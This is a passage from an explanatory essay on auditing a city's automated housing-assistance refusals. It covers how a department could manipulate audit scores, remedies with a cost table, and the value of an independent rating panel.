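An organisation that controls the standard can improve its score without changing any decisions. In the invented city, 120 of the 600 sampled refusals fail the purpose check, which considers, among other things, whether the tenant was likely to face eviction within 60 days. Suppose the housing department persuades the auditor to shorten that period to 30 days, and 50 of the 120 refusals no longer count as failures. The failure rate falls from 20 to 11.7 percent and no longer exceeds the council's limit.

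A department can also get a good score by choosing which results to publish. If the panel judges 100 refusals each quarter and the department publishes only the best quarter of the year, a true failure rate of 20 percent will appear, on average, as about 16 percent. It is harder for outsiders to detect when a department controls the evidence the panel sees, as the documents missing from Wisconsin's food assistance reviews showed.

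Three warning signs are a late change to the standard, a missing round of results and a sample that the department drew itself. The auditor can prevent the first two by publishing the standard, the sampling plan and the date of the report before anyone rates a file. She should also draw the sample without the department's help.

Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives. In the invented city, a tenants' group could choose a second panel to judge 200 of the same files, and the auditor would have to explain any large difference. Gasser and colleagues also want measures to expire unless someone shows they still work. The city's standard could lapse after three years unless its scores still predict evictions. That would force a review even if everyone liked the results. It could also give a hostile council an easy way to end the audit, so the old standard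 should stay in force until a new one replaces it.

### What the remedies cost

These are rough costs for the invented city, on top of the $153,800 for the basic audit:

| Remedy | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| New raters for the next audit | 60 raters × 16 hours of training at $30 | $28,800 |
| Blind recheck by experts | 200 files × 30 minutes at $100 an hour | $10,000 |
| Second panel | 200 files × 5 ratings at $10 | $10,000 |
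| Eviction records after two years | 1,200 applicants × 10 minutes at $30 an hour | $6,000 |
| Interviews at eviction court | 400 tenants at $75 | $30,000 |
| Total | | $84,800 |

Together they increase the budget by more than half. A city that can't afford them all should probably start with the eviction records and the expert recheck, which are cheap and don't depend on the panel's opinion. Replacing only half the raters each year would cut the first item to $14,400. Comparing the new raters' scores with those of the returning half could also help show whether the new raters are harsher.

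If the city keeps ratings out of training, its engineers lose some of the best evidence about the system's mistakes. The city can reduce this loss by telling them at once which rules cause failures and by releasing the individual ratings after it publishes the results. The next audit's score must then come from new files. Even so, engineers will gradually learn what raters like, and the city can't keep the rating standard secret, because tenants and the council have a right to know how it judges its decisions. Eviction records are harder than ratings to influence with good wording.

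### Why an imperfect panel may still be worth having

A panel only has to be better than whatever the organisation would otherwise rely on. At OpenAI, users' reactions favoured releasing the update, but a few trained people sensed a problem. Google kept its raters because judging results by clicks favours clickbait. The OpenAI case is weak evidence on its own, since nobody reports how often expert testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine.

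A stronger argument is that a panel can find failures that an internal target would never count. In the invented city, 90 of the sampled refusals followed the rules but failed the purpose check. Even a poor panel that missed half of them would find 45 tenants whose refusals the department had recorded as correct.

Officials may stop looking for failures once they have a good score. If the council closed its appeals office because the panel reported few failures, the 45 tenants the panel had missed would have nowhere to complain.
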